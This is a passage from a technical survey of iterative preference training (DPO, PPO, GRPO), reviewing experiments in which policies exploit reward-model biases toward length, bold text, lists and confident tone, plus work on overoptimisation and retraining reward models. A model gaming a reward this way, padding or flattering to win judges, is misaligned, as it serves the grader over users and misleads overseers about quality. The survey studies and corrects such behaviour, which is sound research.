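In both the theorem about classifiers and the results about biased rewards, the correlation between a spurious feature and the training labels among current samples drives the spurious preference. In self-training, that correlation comes from the classifier's own mistakes. The classifier's guesses have a correlation of 0.80 with a single spurious feature when the signal contributes nothing to the score, but below 0.01 when the signal's contribution is three times the standard deviation of the noise. An accurate classifier therefore produces labels that are almost free of the spurious feature, and the loss's penalty on noise can remove the rest. A biased judge's labels do not improve in this way, because bullets still predict the winner among equally good answers no matter how good the policy becomes.

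The results differ on whether the effects of a spurious correlation accumulate. They grow without limit when the latest policy is the only reference and all the training data are selected outputs. Keeping the original policy as the reference, blending it with the latest one or adding fresh data limits the total effect. These measures reduce the harm from a biased judge, but a preference already in the policy shrinks only if something counteracts it: a pull back toward a less biased model or data source, a judge that penalises the feature, or the noise penalty in self-training.

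In every round, a developer can count the pairs in which only one answer has bullets, to check whether the feature still varies enough for the preference to be corrected. Among the pairs whose answers have equally good content, the developer can then measure how often the bulleted answer wins. A rate near 50 per cent suggests that the comparisons don't favour bullets, but only if there are enough of these pairs to measure it reliably.

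## Do length and formatting grow over rounds in experiments, and do corrections hold?

Theory predicts that a policy's preference for length will accumulate if a judge with a fixed bias toward long answers labels every round and the latest policy always becomes the reference. Several groups have trained models in almost exactly this way, using iterative DPO with an unchanging reward model that labels fresh samples each round. The models' answers got longer and more heavily formatted. Length penalties stopped the growth in one experiment and barely slowed it in another. In a third, which did not train in repeated rounds, a penalty shortened answers but made the model overconfident.

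### The same amount of data in more rounds

In *AIPO* (2024), Shen, Wang and colleagues tested whether the number of rounds itself matters. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on a fixed total number of preference pairs and varied how many rounds the pairs were split across. In each round, the latest version of the model wrote new prompts and answers, and PairRM, a small ranking model, picked the best and worst answer to each prompt. Using more rounds with fewer pairs in each led to higher scores and more stable training, but also to much longer answers.

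Some of the growth in length appears within a single round, when the policy trains on its own answers. With the same 60,000 prompts and PairRM as the judge, a policy trained on other models' answers wrote answers averaging 1,623 characters, while one trained on its own answers averaged 2,198. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 16.4 to 25.2 per cent, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 20.8 to 23.7, so most of the raw gain was due to length according to the benchmark's correction.

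Shen and colleagues trace the problem to how similar self-sampled answers are. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the winner and loser averaged 0.64 when other models wrote them and 0.86 when the policy did. The policy's log-probabilities for the two answers differed on average by about 100 when other models wrote them and by less than 3 when the policy did. They suggest that PairRM cannot reliably rank such similar answers, while DPO still pushes their probabilities apart.

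This explanation is incomplete because random ranking errors would not favour long answers. A judge with a slight length bias would favour them, because the bias determines more of its choices when the answers are equally good.

### A loss that depends on the reference policy's own preference

To reduce the problem, Shen and colleagues changed the DPO loss. Let $s_\theta=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$ measure how much more likely the policy is to write the winner than the loser, and let $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference policy. Their loss is

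$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big]$$

The first term gives more weight to pairs where the reference policy already assigned the winner the higher probability, and less weight to other pairs. The second term keeps the winner's probability from falling during training. Setting $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

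The first term acts as a length penalty, even though length doesn't appear in it. A long answer is usually less probable than a short one because its probability is a product over more tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). In the self-generated data, each token lowered the log-probability by about 0.27, so a winner 50 tokens longer than its loser would have an $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of about −13. With the illustrative values $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, this pair starts training with a weight of 0.34, and a pair whose winner is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.66. Ordinary DPO starts both at 0.5.

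The exact solution also points to a risk. Leaving out the second term, the optimum is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1, so each round strengthens the last policy's preferences. Suppose the policy is twice as likely to write a particular bulleted answer as an equally long plain one, and the judge rates them equally. With $\alpha=0.5$, the odds grow from 2 to 2.8 after one round and 4.8 after two. A correction that limits length could therefore strengthen a preference for bullets. The experiments track length and benchmark scores, so they don't test this prediction.

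In those experiments, the new loss gave better scores than DPO at the same answer length, but it didn't always keep answers short. With it, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.6 per cent with answers of 2,423 characters, compared with 26.0 per cent and 2,130 characters after one round of DPO on self-generated data. SimPO, a training loss that divides an answer's log-probability by its length to discourage padding, produced the longest answers of any method in repeated rounds. Stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length.

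### A length penalty over three rounds

The clearest success for a length penalty also dates from 2024. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds with a 34-billion-parameter reward model, Starling-RM-34B, as the judge. The first round used existing answers from other models. In later rounds, the policy supplied both answers, and each round started from the latest policy and used it as the reference. Their loss adds the length difference, in tokens, to the implicit reward margin $m$:

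$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\big]$$

The added term discourages length, although it may look like a reward for long winners. When the winner is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy needs a smaller margin to explain the label. At the optimum, the margin equals the difference in reward minus $\alpha$ times the difference in length, so the policy behaves as if each token lowered the reward by $\alpha$. With the paper's value of 0.02, a winner that is 50 tokens longer than the loser starts with a training weight of 0.27, compared with 0.73 for one that is 50 tokens shorter.

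With exact updates and a moving reference, this penalty adds up over rounds just as the judge's bias does. A penalty that cancels the bias in one round would keep cancelling it, but if the penalty is too small, the remaining bias would grow every round.

Liu and colleagues applied no penalty in the first round because they considered answers of around 2,000 characters acceptable. They applied the penalty in the second and third rounds.

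| Policy | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| After round 1, no penalty yet | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| After round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| After round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| After round 3, never penalised | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

Without the penalty, answers became about four times as long as the starting model's and contained meaningless repetition. The unpenalised policy had the highest raw win rate but scored 6.41 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions graded by GPT-4. The starting model scored 6.59 and the penalised policy 7.02. In the penalised run, the reward model's average score for the policy's samples rose from −5.28 to −4.31 between the second and third rounds. Answers on AlpacaEval had become slightly shorter by then, so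 length can't easily explain the rise.

Other results were less favourable. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, the penalised policy won 20.7 per cent of comparisons, while a policy trained only on the first round's data won 22.1 per cent. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7 per cent after the first round to 66.4 after the second and 65.8 after the third. The fall began when the penalty was introduced, which may have led the policy to write out fewer steps, but training also switched to self-generated answers at that point. Without GSM8K results for the unpenalised policy, the two possible causes can't be separated.

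### Bold text and lists grow too

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied seven features: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone, such as opening with "Sure". In votes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, 39 per cent of preferred answers contained lists, compared with 32 per cent of rejected ones. To separate format from content, the researchers removed one feature at a time from existing answers and asked judges to compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time and the version with a list 75.8 per cent, counting ties as half a win.

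Very little data was needed to create such a bias. They first trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs with all bold text and lists filtered out. It preferred lists in 51 per cent of test pairs and bold text in 57.5 per cent. They then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in format, with the formatted answer labelled as the winner. When these pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 77.5 per cent and the preference for bold text to 88 per cent. Each test used 200 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these changes are far too large to be chance.

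This bias affects what users see even without training the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, increasing $n$ from 1 to 256 raised the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers with bold text from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. The increase is limited because the answers still come from the original policy, whereas training changes the policy that generates the next round's answers.

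The main comparison held the prompts and the judge constant. Zhang and colleagues took a model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning and trained it on 60,000 prompts, either all at once or in three rounds of 20,000. They used a reward model with both injected biases as the judge and updated the reference policy every round.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
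|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| One round, 60,000 prompts | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Three rounds, 20,000 prompts each | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

After its first round, the iterative policy was already about as biased as the policy trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. Most of the additional bias therefore came from sampling and judging again, not from the amount of data.

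The single large round raised the log-odds of bold text by about 2.5 and of lists by about 0.8. In theory, an exact update with a constant reward error would add the same amount in each of the three smaller rounds. By a rough calculation, that would have put bold text in 86 per cent of answers and lists in 80 per cent. The actual shares were 27 and 56 per cent, so the bias accumulated more slowly than predicted. Training may have stopped short of the optimum, or the preference pairs may have varied less in format in later rounds.

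The length-controlled win rate rose in every round, from 10.2 to 20.7, 28.3 and 33.1 per cent. Formatting increased too, but a developer tracking only the win rate would have seen steady progress. Some of that progress was probably real, since accuracy on GSM8K also rose, from 76.9 to 80.5 per cent. The experiment doesn't show how much of the extra formatting came from the injected bias. Another group's policy, trained by iterative DPO with a reward model built from ordinary preference data, used bold text in 41.5 per cent of its answers.

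Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They had it produce two scores, one for quality and one for format, and trained the sum to predict the label. An extra loss term penalises any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89 to 50.5 per cent and the preference for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, while accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark stayed about the same. Deleting every pair that contained these features also removed the bias, but it discarded 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model less accurate. They did not train a policy against the corrected reward model over several rounds, so it's unclear whether the remaining bias would accumulate.

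### Preserving the original mix of preferences

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to keep the whole mix of preferred features constant rather than penalise individual features. They divide preferences into five areas (style, tone, harmlessness, the user's background knowledge and informativeness), each with five options. The options for style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. GPT-4o infers from each labelled pair which option in each area explains the choice.

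To measure drift, GPT-4o also identifies the most prominent option in each answer that a policy writes. If $P_0$ is the distribution of options in the initial policy's answers and $P_t$ is the distribution after round $t$, the drift is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_t)=\sum_k P_0(k)\,\log\frac{P_0(k)}{P_t(k)}$$

For example, if the share of answers that emphasise depth rose from 65 to 82 per cent and the other options shrank in proportion, the drift would be about 0.08. This measure counts every change in the mix, so a policy that came to emphasise accuracy for good reasons would also show drift.

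The correction starts with a classifier that learns to predict the preferred options for a new prompt. Its predictions exaggerate common options. On informativeness, depth accounts for 65 per cent of the original human preferences but 82 per cent of the classifier's predictions. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the predictions until their overall mix roughly matches the original one, which brings depth down to 61 per cent. GPT-4o then turns the chosen options into two different sets of written instructions, and the policy writes one answer under each. Because the instructions differ, there is more contrast between the answers being labelled.

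The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained for four rounds of 5,000 prompts. Under plain iterative DPO with PairRM as the judge, the mix of features moved away from its starting point over the rounds. With the correction, it changed little. The corrected policy's implicit preferences also agreed more with human labels over the rounds, rising steadily from 47 to 73 per cent agreement on harmlessness and from 63 to 81 per cent on honesty. Both figures fell under plain iterative DPO.

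The correction did not target length, but the length results show that a problem can take more than one round to appear. Under plain iterative DPO, the average response grew from 1,409 to 1,709 characters over four rounds, and only 9 of those 300 characters were added in the first round. The corrected policy's average went from 1,135 to 1,187 over the same number of rounds, and its length-controlled win rate was higher, at 15.2 per cent compared with 13.1.

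The two runs used different judges, because the corrected method labels pairs with the policy's own implicit reward. Without the correction, the self-judging method produced answers of 2,412 characters, so the change of judge doesn't explain the shorter answers. Preserving the mix may not explain them either. When Kim and colleagues assigned the options at random, answers still averaged only 1,211 characters, though the win rate fell to 11.6 per cent. Most of the shortening therefore seems to come from giving the policy varied written instructions, while matching options to prompts improves quality.

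Preservation is also limited because it anchors the policy to the preferences in the original data, including any spurious ones. If raters overvalued depth at the start, the method keeps that bias at its original level instead of removing it.

### Why a length penalty can hold in one experiment and fail in another

Kim and colleagues also added two standard length corrections to plain iterative DPO. The first subtracted 0.001 times the answer's length from the reward before choosing the winner. The second, R-DPO, used the same kind of loss as Liu and colleagues but with half their coefficient (0.01). After four rounds, answers were 1,689 characters long with the first correction and 1,613 with the second, compared with 1,709 without a correction. Neither correction improved the length-controlled win rate.

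The first correction was weak partly because it changed the reward and not the loss. DPO uses only the label, so subtracting a small amount from the reward matters only if it changes which answer wins. A length difference of 100 between two answers changes the gap between their rewards by 0.1, which leaves most labels unchanged. A length term in the loss affects every pair whose answers differ in length.

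The coefficients were also chosen after the first round, when there was almost no growth to correct. The R-DPO setting that worked best then cut the average answer from 1,418 to 1,385 characters. That looked sufficient because answers were shorter than at the start, but three rounds later they were 14 per cent longer than at the start. Simply increasing the penalty wasn't an easy fix, since a coefficient ten times as large had performed worse in the first round, producing answers of 1,519 characters. Liu and colleagues applied their penalty only once answers had reached the length they wanted, and searched for a suitable $\beta$ in every round, which may be why their correction kept working.

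### When pressure moves to another feature

A drop in average answer length doesn't establish that a length penalty has worked, because features of style tend to vary together. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how suppressing one feature can strengthen another. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to both length and a confident tone, and longer answers contain more hedging and so sound less confident. Rewarding length then limits how confident the answers sound, and a length penalty removes that limit.

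If the features follow a Gaussian distribution among the reference policy's answers, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward gives them weights $g$, an exact round shifts their averages by $\Sigma g/\beta$. For example, suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1, their correlation is −0.5, and $\beta=1$.

| | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
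|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Penalty cancels the weight on length | 0 | 0.3 | −0.15 | +0.30 |

Confidence rises three times as much as before, even though the reward model rewards it no more. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the shifts add up. After three rounds, confidence has risen by 0.9 instead of 0.3, while answers have become shorter, so the length problem appears solved.

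To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a fixed reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from an answer's reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
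|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

Training without a penalty left confidence and quiz accuracy at the starting model's level, which is strong evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, and the model's tendency to give in to users who disagreed with it didn't change measurably. It is less clear how the penalty lowered quiz accuracy. The policy may have exploited the reward model's bias toward confidence, as *Reward Bias Substitution* argues, or it may have dropped reasoning that helped it answer correctly. None of the runs continued into further rounds, so the calculated growth over rounds remains a prediction.

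Other work has found similar side effects. Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model with a later version that its developers had trained on data meant to remove several biases. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 per cent, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 per cent. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) report in *BA-DPO* that methods designed to correct for length leave another bias in place or replace one shortcut with another.

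*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution. The proof uses four cases where the test answers and all their scores are identical and only the reference policy differs. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up a new bias, one exchanges one bias for another with no gain, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare the policies' own answers with and without the correction, and measure other features as well as the targeted one. The paper surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to do this.

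In a re-test, a published correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and best-of-n sampling compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. For one reward model, using the corrected scores to select answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points.

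### How much length should a correction remove?

The experiments differ in several ways, so their results are easier to compare side by side. Lengths are in characters unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Fixed judge | Rounds | Feature | Without a correction | With a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | PairRM | Several | Length | Grows as rounds increase | Higher scores at the same length |
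| Liu and colleagues | Starling-RM-34B | 3 | Length | 1,376 to about 5,600 | 2,045 with a penalty in the loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward model with injected biases | 3 | Bold text; lists | 0.4% to 26.9%; 27.0% to 55.6% | Corrected judge not tested in rounds |
| Kim and colleagues | PairRM | 4 | Length | 1,409 to 1,709 | 1,689 and 1,613 with penalties; 1,187 with preserved features and self-judging |
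| *Reward Bias Substitution* | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | No repeated rounds | Length; confidence | 204 tokens; 0.80 | 170 tokens; 0.84 |

A length penalty was most useful where the uncorrected answers were full of repetition. Removing that text did little harm and improved the length-controlled win rate by five points. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, answers averaged only 204 tokens before the penalty, and accuracy fell sharply when they were cut by a sixth. The Ling Team's length penalty, which did the most harm in mathematics and coding, fits this pattern.

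Ferrara and colleagues try to learn the right penalty from the labels by adding a bias term for each annotator to the DPO margin. The term is similar to Liu and colleagues' length term, but its coefficient is learned during training. In a single round on real human judgements, the method removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

They also prove that comparing annotators' labels can show how much more one favours length than another, but not how much they all overvalue it, because the labels would be identical if long answers really were better by that amount. With one fixed judge, there is no second annotator to compare, so the labels alone can't show how much of its preference for length is a mistake.

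The developer therefore has to choose a target. By default, the method of Ferrara and colleagues keeps a feature about as common as it is in the reference policy. If each round used the latest policy as its reference, the target would move, and any lengthening left after one round would become the next round's starting point. A fixed target would avoid this.

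## Does retraining the reward model every round remove its errors?

The judges in the length experiments never changed, so any preference for padding in the first round remained in the last. Developers can instead collect new labels on the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model before each round. If the labels are accurate, this corrects many of the errors that the last policy exploited, but not all. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, gains flattened after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four.

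### Correcting the reward model where the policy has moved

Suppose the first reward model is trained on answers about the bicycle chain that are 30 to 90 words long. In that range, longer answers usually contain more useful steps, so the model scores them higher. It extrapolates this pattern to 300-word answers, which were not in its training data, and scores them higher still. Training then moves the policy toward 300-word answers. When raters compare the new answers, they pick the less padded one in each pair, and the retrained reward model learns that extra length no longer helps.

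The next policy gets no extra reward for padding, so training pushes it toward whatever else the new reward model overvalues. Whether retraining eventually removes all the errors depends partly on what the developer does with the old labels. For example, a reward model might overvalue padding by 3 points, flattery by 2 and product recommendations by 1. In each round of this example, the policy adopts the habit that the reward model overvalues most, and raters' labels on its answers correct only that error. The table shows which habit the policy exploits, given these illustrative numbers.

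| Round | Reward model trained on the newest labels only | Reward model trained on all labels so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Padding (3) | Padding (3) |
| 2 | Flattery (2) | Flattery (2) |
| 3 | Padding (3) | Product recommendations (1) |
| 4 | Flattery (2) | None |

Each round trains a new reward model from scratch. If the round 3 model trains only on the newest labels, its data includes flattering answers but no padded ones, so it goes back to rewarding padding. Training on the labels from every round removes the errors one at a time. Real reward models have many more than three errors, and correcting one may create another, so the right-hand column is optimistic.

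New labels are also limited if both answers in every pair come from the latest policy. Comparing a 280-word answer with a 320-word one doesn't directly show whether either is better than a 90-word answer, so the reward model has to infer that from the trend among long answers. A developer could supply the missing comparison by pairing some new answers with old ones.

### The overoptimisation curve

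The standard description of what happens within one round comes from the gold-model simulation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_R\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_R$ depend on the reward model ($\beta_R$ is unrelated to the penalty $\beta$). The gold reward rises at first, peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta_R-1}$ and is back at its starting value by about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_R$, so their policies could train further before quality fell.

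DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's comparisons. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what the curve would imply for repeated rounds. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and retrains the reward model before each one. If every new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta_R$, and the distances add up, the total gain is

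$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta_R\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_R\log d+\beta_R\log k)$$

Retraining the reward model in each of $k$ rounds adds $\beta_R\,d\log k$ to the gain from a single round over the same distance $d$. The peak gain becomes $k$ times as high and occurs $k$ times further out, so four rounds would give four times the best gain of one. Gao and colleagues warned that this might hold only up to some number of rounds, and they left testing the assumptions to others.

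Retraining leaves $\alpha$ unchanged in this formula. They describe two ways length can mislead a reward model. Length may indicate quality among the training answers but stop doing so in much longer ones, an extrapolation error that contributes to $\beta_R$. Alternatively, length may accompany quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case adding words never helps. They expect this second error to act like noise in the reward, which lowers $\alpha$. On these assumptions, repeated rounds limit the damage from extrapolation but not from a misleading correlation. Assuming a constant $\alpha$ may be too pessimistic, because once a policy has started padding its answers, they vary in length without varying in content, and accurate labels on them can weaken the correlation.

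### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested the question that the formula leaves open. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model served as the rater. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. They then trained a new reward model on the labels, always starting from the same base model, and used PPO to train the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for most settings and four for the one that combined a reset policy with the newest labels and newest reward model.

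They varied three parts of the procedure:

| Design choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best; sampling was slightly better than the newest round only |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model; mean score of all the reward models; lowest score of all; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
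| Starting policy | Original model (reset); latest policy (continued); a blend of the two | Resetting was the most robust |

With pooled labels and a reset policy, the learned reward and the gold reward moved closer together every round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at large divergences for every method of combining the labels. Pooling gave the highest gold reward, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200, and its advantage appeared by the second round.

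Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others still had 1,000. But the reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that labels on a trained policy's answers are more useful than labels on the original policy's answers. In a 2022 test by Bai and colleagues, a mixture of old and new comparisons likewise produced a better policy than an equal number of old ones.

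Combining reward models did not work as well as combining labels. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores of all the rounds' models did not clearly improve on using the newest one. Larger reward models raised gold scores in every case, most of all when the policy trained on the mean or the lowest of the models' scores. By the fourth round, those two methods came close to pooled labels. A developer who can no longer access old comparisons, but has kept the reward models trained on them, may therefore still be able to use some of that information.

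### Why continued training failed to recover

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. When each round reset the policy and trained the reward model on a sample of labels from all rounds, results improved every round. When the policy instead continued from its latest weights, with labels sampled the same way, it overoptimised in each of the first two rounds. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward model kept receiving new labels.

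Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become less varied. That would explain why an improved reward model could not repair the policy. As in the earlier example of the bulleted lists, training can't reinforce answers that the policy almost never writes.

The blended start was a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. Performance improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Blending worked better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues think it might match resetting given more rounds.

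Continued training also moved the reference policy, because the KL penalty applied to the divergence from each round's starting point. This probably mattered little here, because the penalty coefficient was 0.0001 and even a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. The difference between the runs therefore comes almost entirely from their starting weights.

The penalty was so small, and the 6,000 steps per round so rigidly fixed, that nothing stopped a round at its peak. The experiment shows that continuing from an overoptimised policy is dangerous, but not that continued training fails when a developer stops each round early and starts the next from the best version. Resetting also limits how much a policy can improve, because it gets only one round's 6,000 steps of training.

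### Why some errors remain

Average scores can hide errors in individual answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of learned rewards with that of gold rewards, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the two distributions were closest when the policy produced answers like those in the reward model's training data. They diverged again as training moved the policy further from that data, fastest in the first round. One would expect this if each new policy produces answers that the latest labels did not cover.

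Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. A reward model would be stable if training a policy against it, labelling that policy's answers and retraining gave the same reward model again. Earlier work on models that influence their own future data proves that repeated retraining reaches such a stable point under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model produces only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO does not generally satisfy this. For example, under the multiplicative update with a penalty of 0.0001, changing the difference between two answers' rewards by 0.001 changes their odds at the optimum by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

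The slowdown after three rounds may have a simpler cause. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then used each one to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward they could reach with $M$ comparisons grew roughly as

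$$a+b\sqrt{\log M}$$

for constants $a$ and $b$. If pooled rounds followed this law, the third thousand comparisons would add 56 per cent as much as the second thousand, and the fourth would add 39 per cent. Diminishing returns to data would then be enough to flatten the gains, even if every label corrected a real error.

The law may not apply to repeated rounds, though. Aouad and colleagues drew all their answers from one fixed policy, and their proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know which answers are good. Under those conditions, comparisons can at most identify the best answer in an ordinary batch. A policy trained on earlier labels supplies a better batch, so later comparisons could be more useful than the law implies. They list this kind of adaptive collection as a question for future work.

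### What the simulation leaves untested

The simulation used small reward models, so it could overstate the errors that a large one would keep. A model with 70 million parameters had to imitate one with 100 times as many, and may have been unable to represent some of the larger model's judgements. More rounds of labels wouldn't fix that. Small models may also rely more on style, since the 2024 work on DPO found that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length.

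The first round may also be a weak baseline. In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, and repeating the same data four times did not help. If a similar threshold applied to Wolf and colleagues' reward models, 1,000 comparisons would have been too few, and some of the improvement from pooling would have come simply from having enough data. Wolf and colleagues did not report a run that used all 4,000 comparisons on the original policy's answers, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the amount of data alone.

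Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters began to overoptimise at almost the same KL divergence, which supports studying the effect in small policies. However, they cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern might not hold for models that could.

The simulated rater was also unusually good, because the gold model applies the same standard to every answer in every round, while human raters disagree with each other and with themselves. More labels can probably make up for random disagreement. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the gold reward still grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although the fit was slightly looser. A mistake that most raters share is harder to correct, because new labels repeat it.

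Wolf and colleagues did not measure any spurious features, which is their most important omission for this question. They measured the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward, which can't reveal a preference for length that both models share. A later paper, *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), tracked a bias correlated with answer quality. It found that the bias kept growing in the early rounds of retraining and was suppressed by the fifth round, but this came with smaller gains in quality.

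### Updating a mathematics model and its reward model together

Mathematics is a more favourable case because its answers can be checked. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, together with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In every round, the current version of Qwen solved a set of competition problems, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, marked each step as right or wrong. The researchers used those marks to update the reward model, which then ranked several solutions to each problem by their weakest step. Finally, they used DPO to train Qwen to prefer the highest-ranked solution over the lowest.

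The policy's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 62.7 after the first round, then to 64.0 after the second and 65.8 after the third. Both models continued from their latest weights, so continued training doesn't always fail. The reward model also improved, but unevenly. The table gives its scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in solutions. Scores are out of 100 and fall when the model misses a mistake or rejects correct work.

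| Source of the problems | Before joint training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.4 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 83.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 72.9 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.0 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| OmniMATH | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.5 |

The gains were on school mathematics and on problems like those used for training, with almost none on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the score for recognising wrong solutions rose from 77.5 to 83.8, but the score for recognising correct ones fell from 64.3 to 53.7. The reward model may have become more likely to label any solution wrong, which would replace one kind of error with another.

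Tu and colleagues also tested whether an updated reward model is better for the current policy than the previous one. They scored the same solutions from the policy with both models and used each model's scores to choose a final answer. Switching to the updated model changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.1 percentage points, and most changes were improvements. Retraining therefore helped the reward model judge the current policy's work, but not by much in any single round.

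Reference answers make errors like these easier to find. In single-round experiments, Tu and colleagues found solutions that the reward model scored highly despite a wrong final answer, and used them as the rejected responses in DPO pairs. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.8 to 64.0 but made almost no difference to two other models.

Checking an answer is also easier than producing one, so a simple rule can supervise a model on problems it often gets wrong. Unlike a learned reward, the rule doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, because a wrong final answer fails the check however long the solution is or how confident it sounds.

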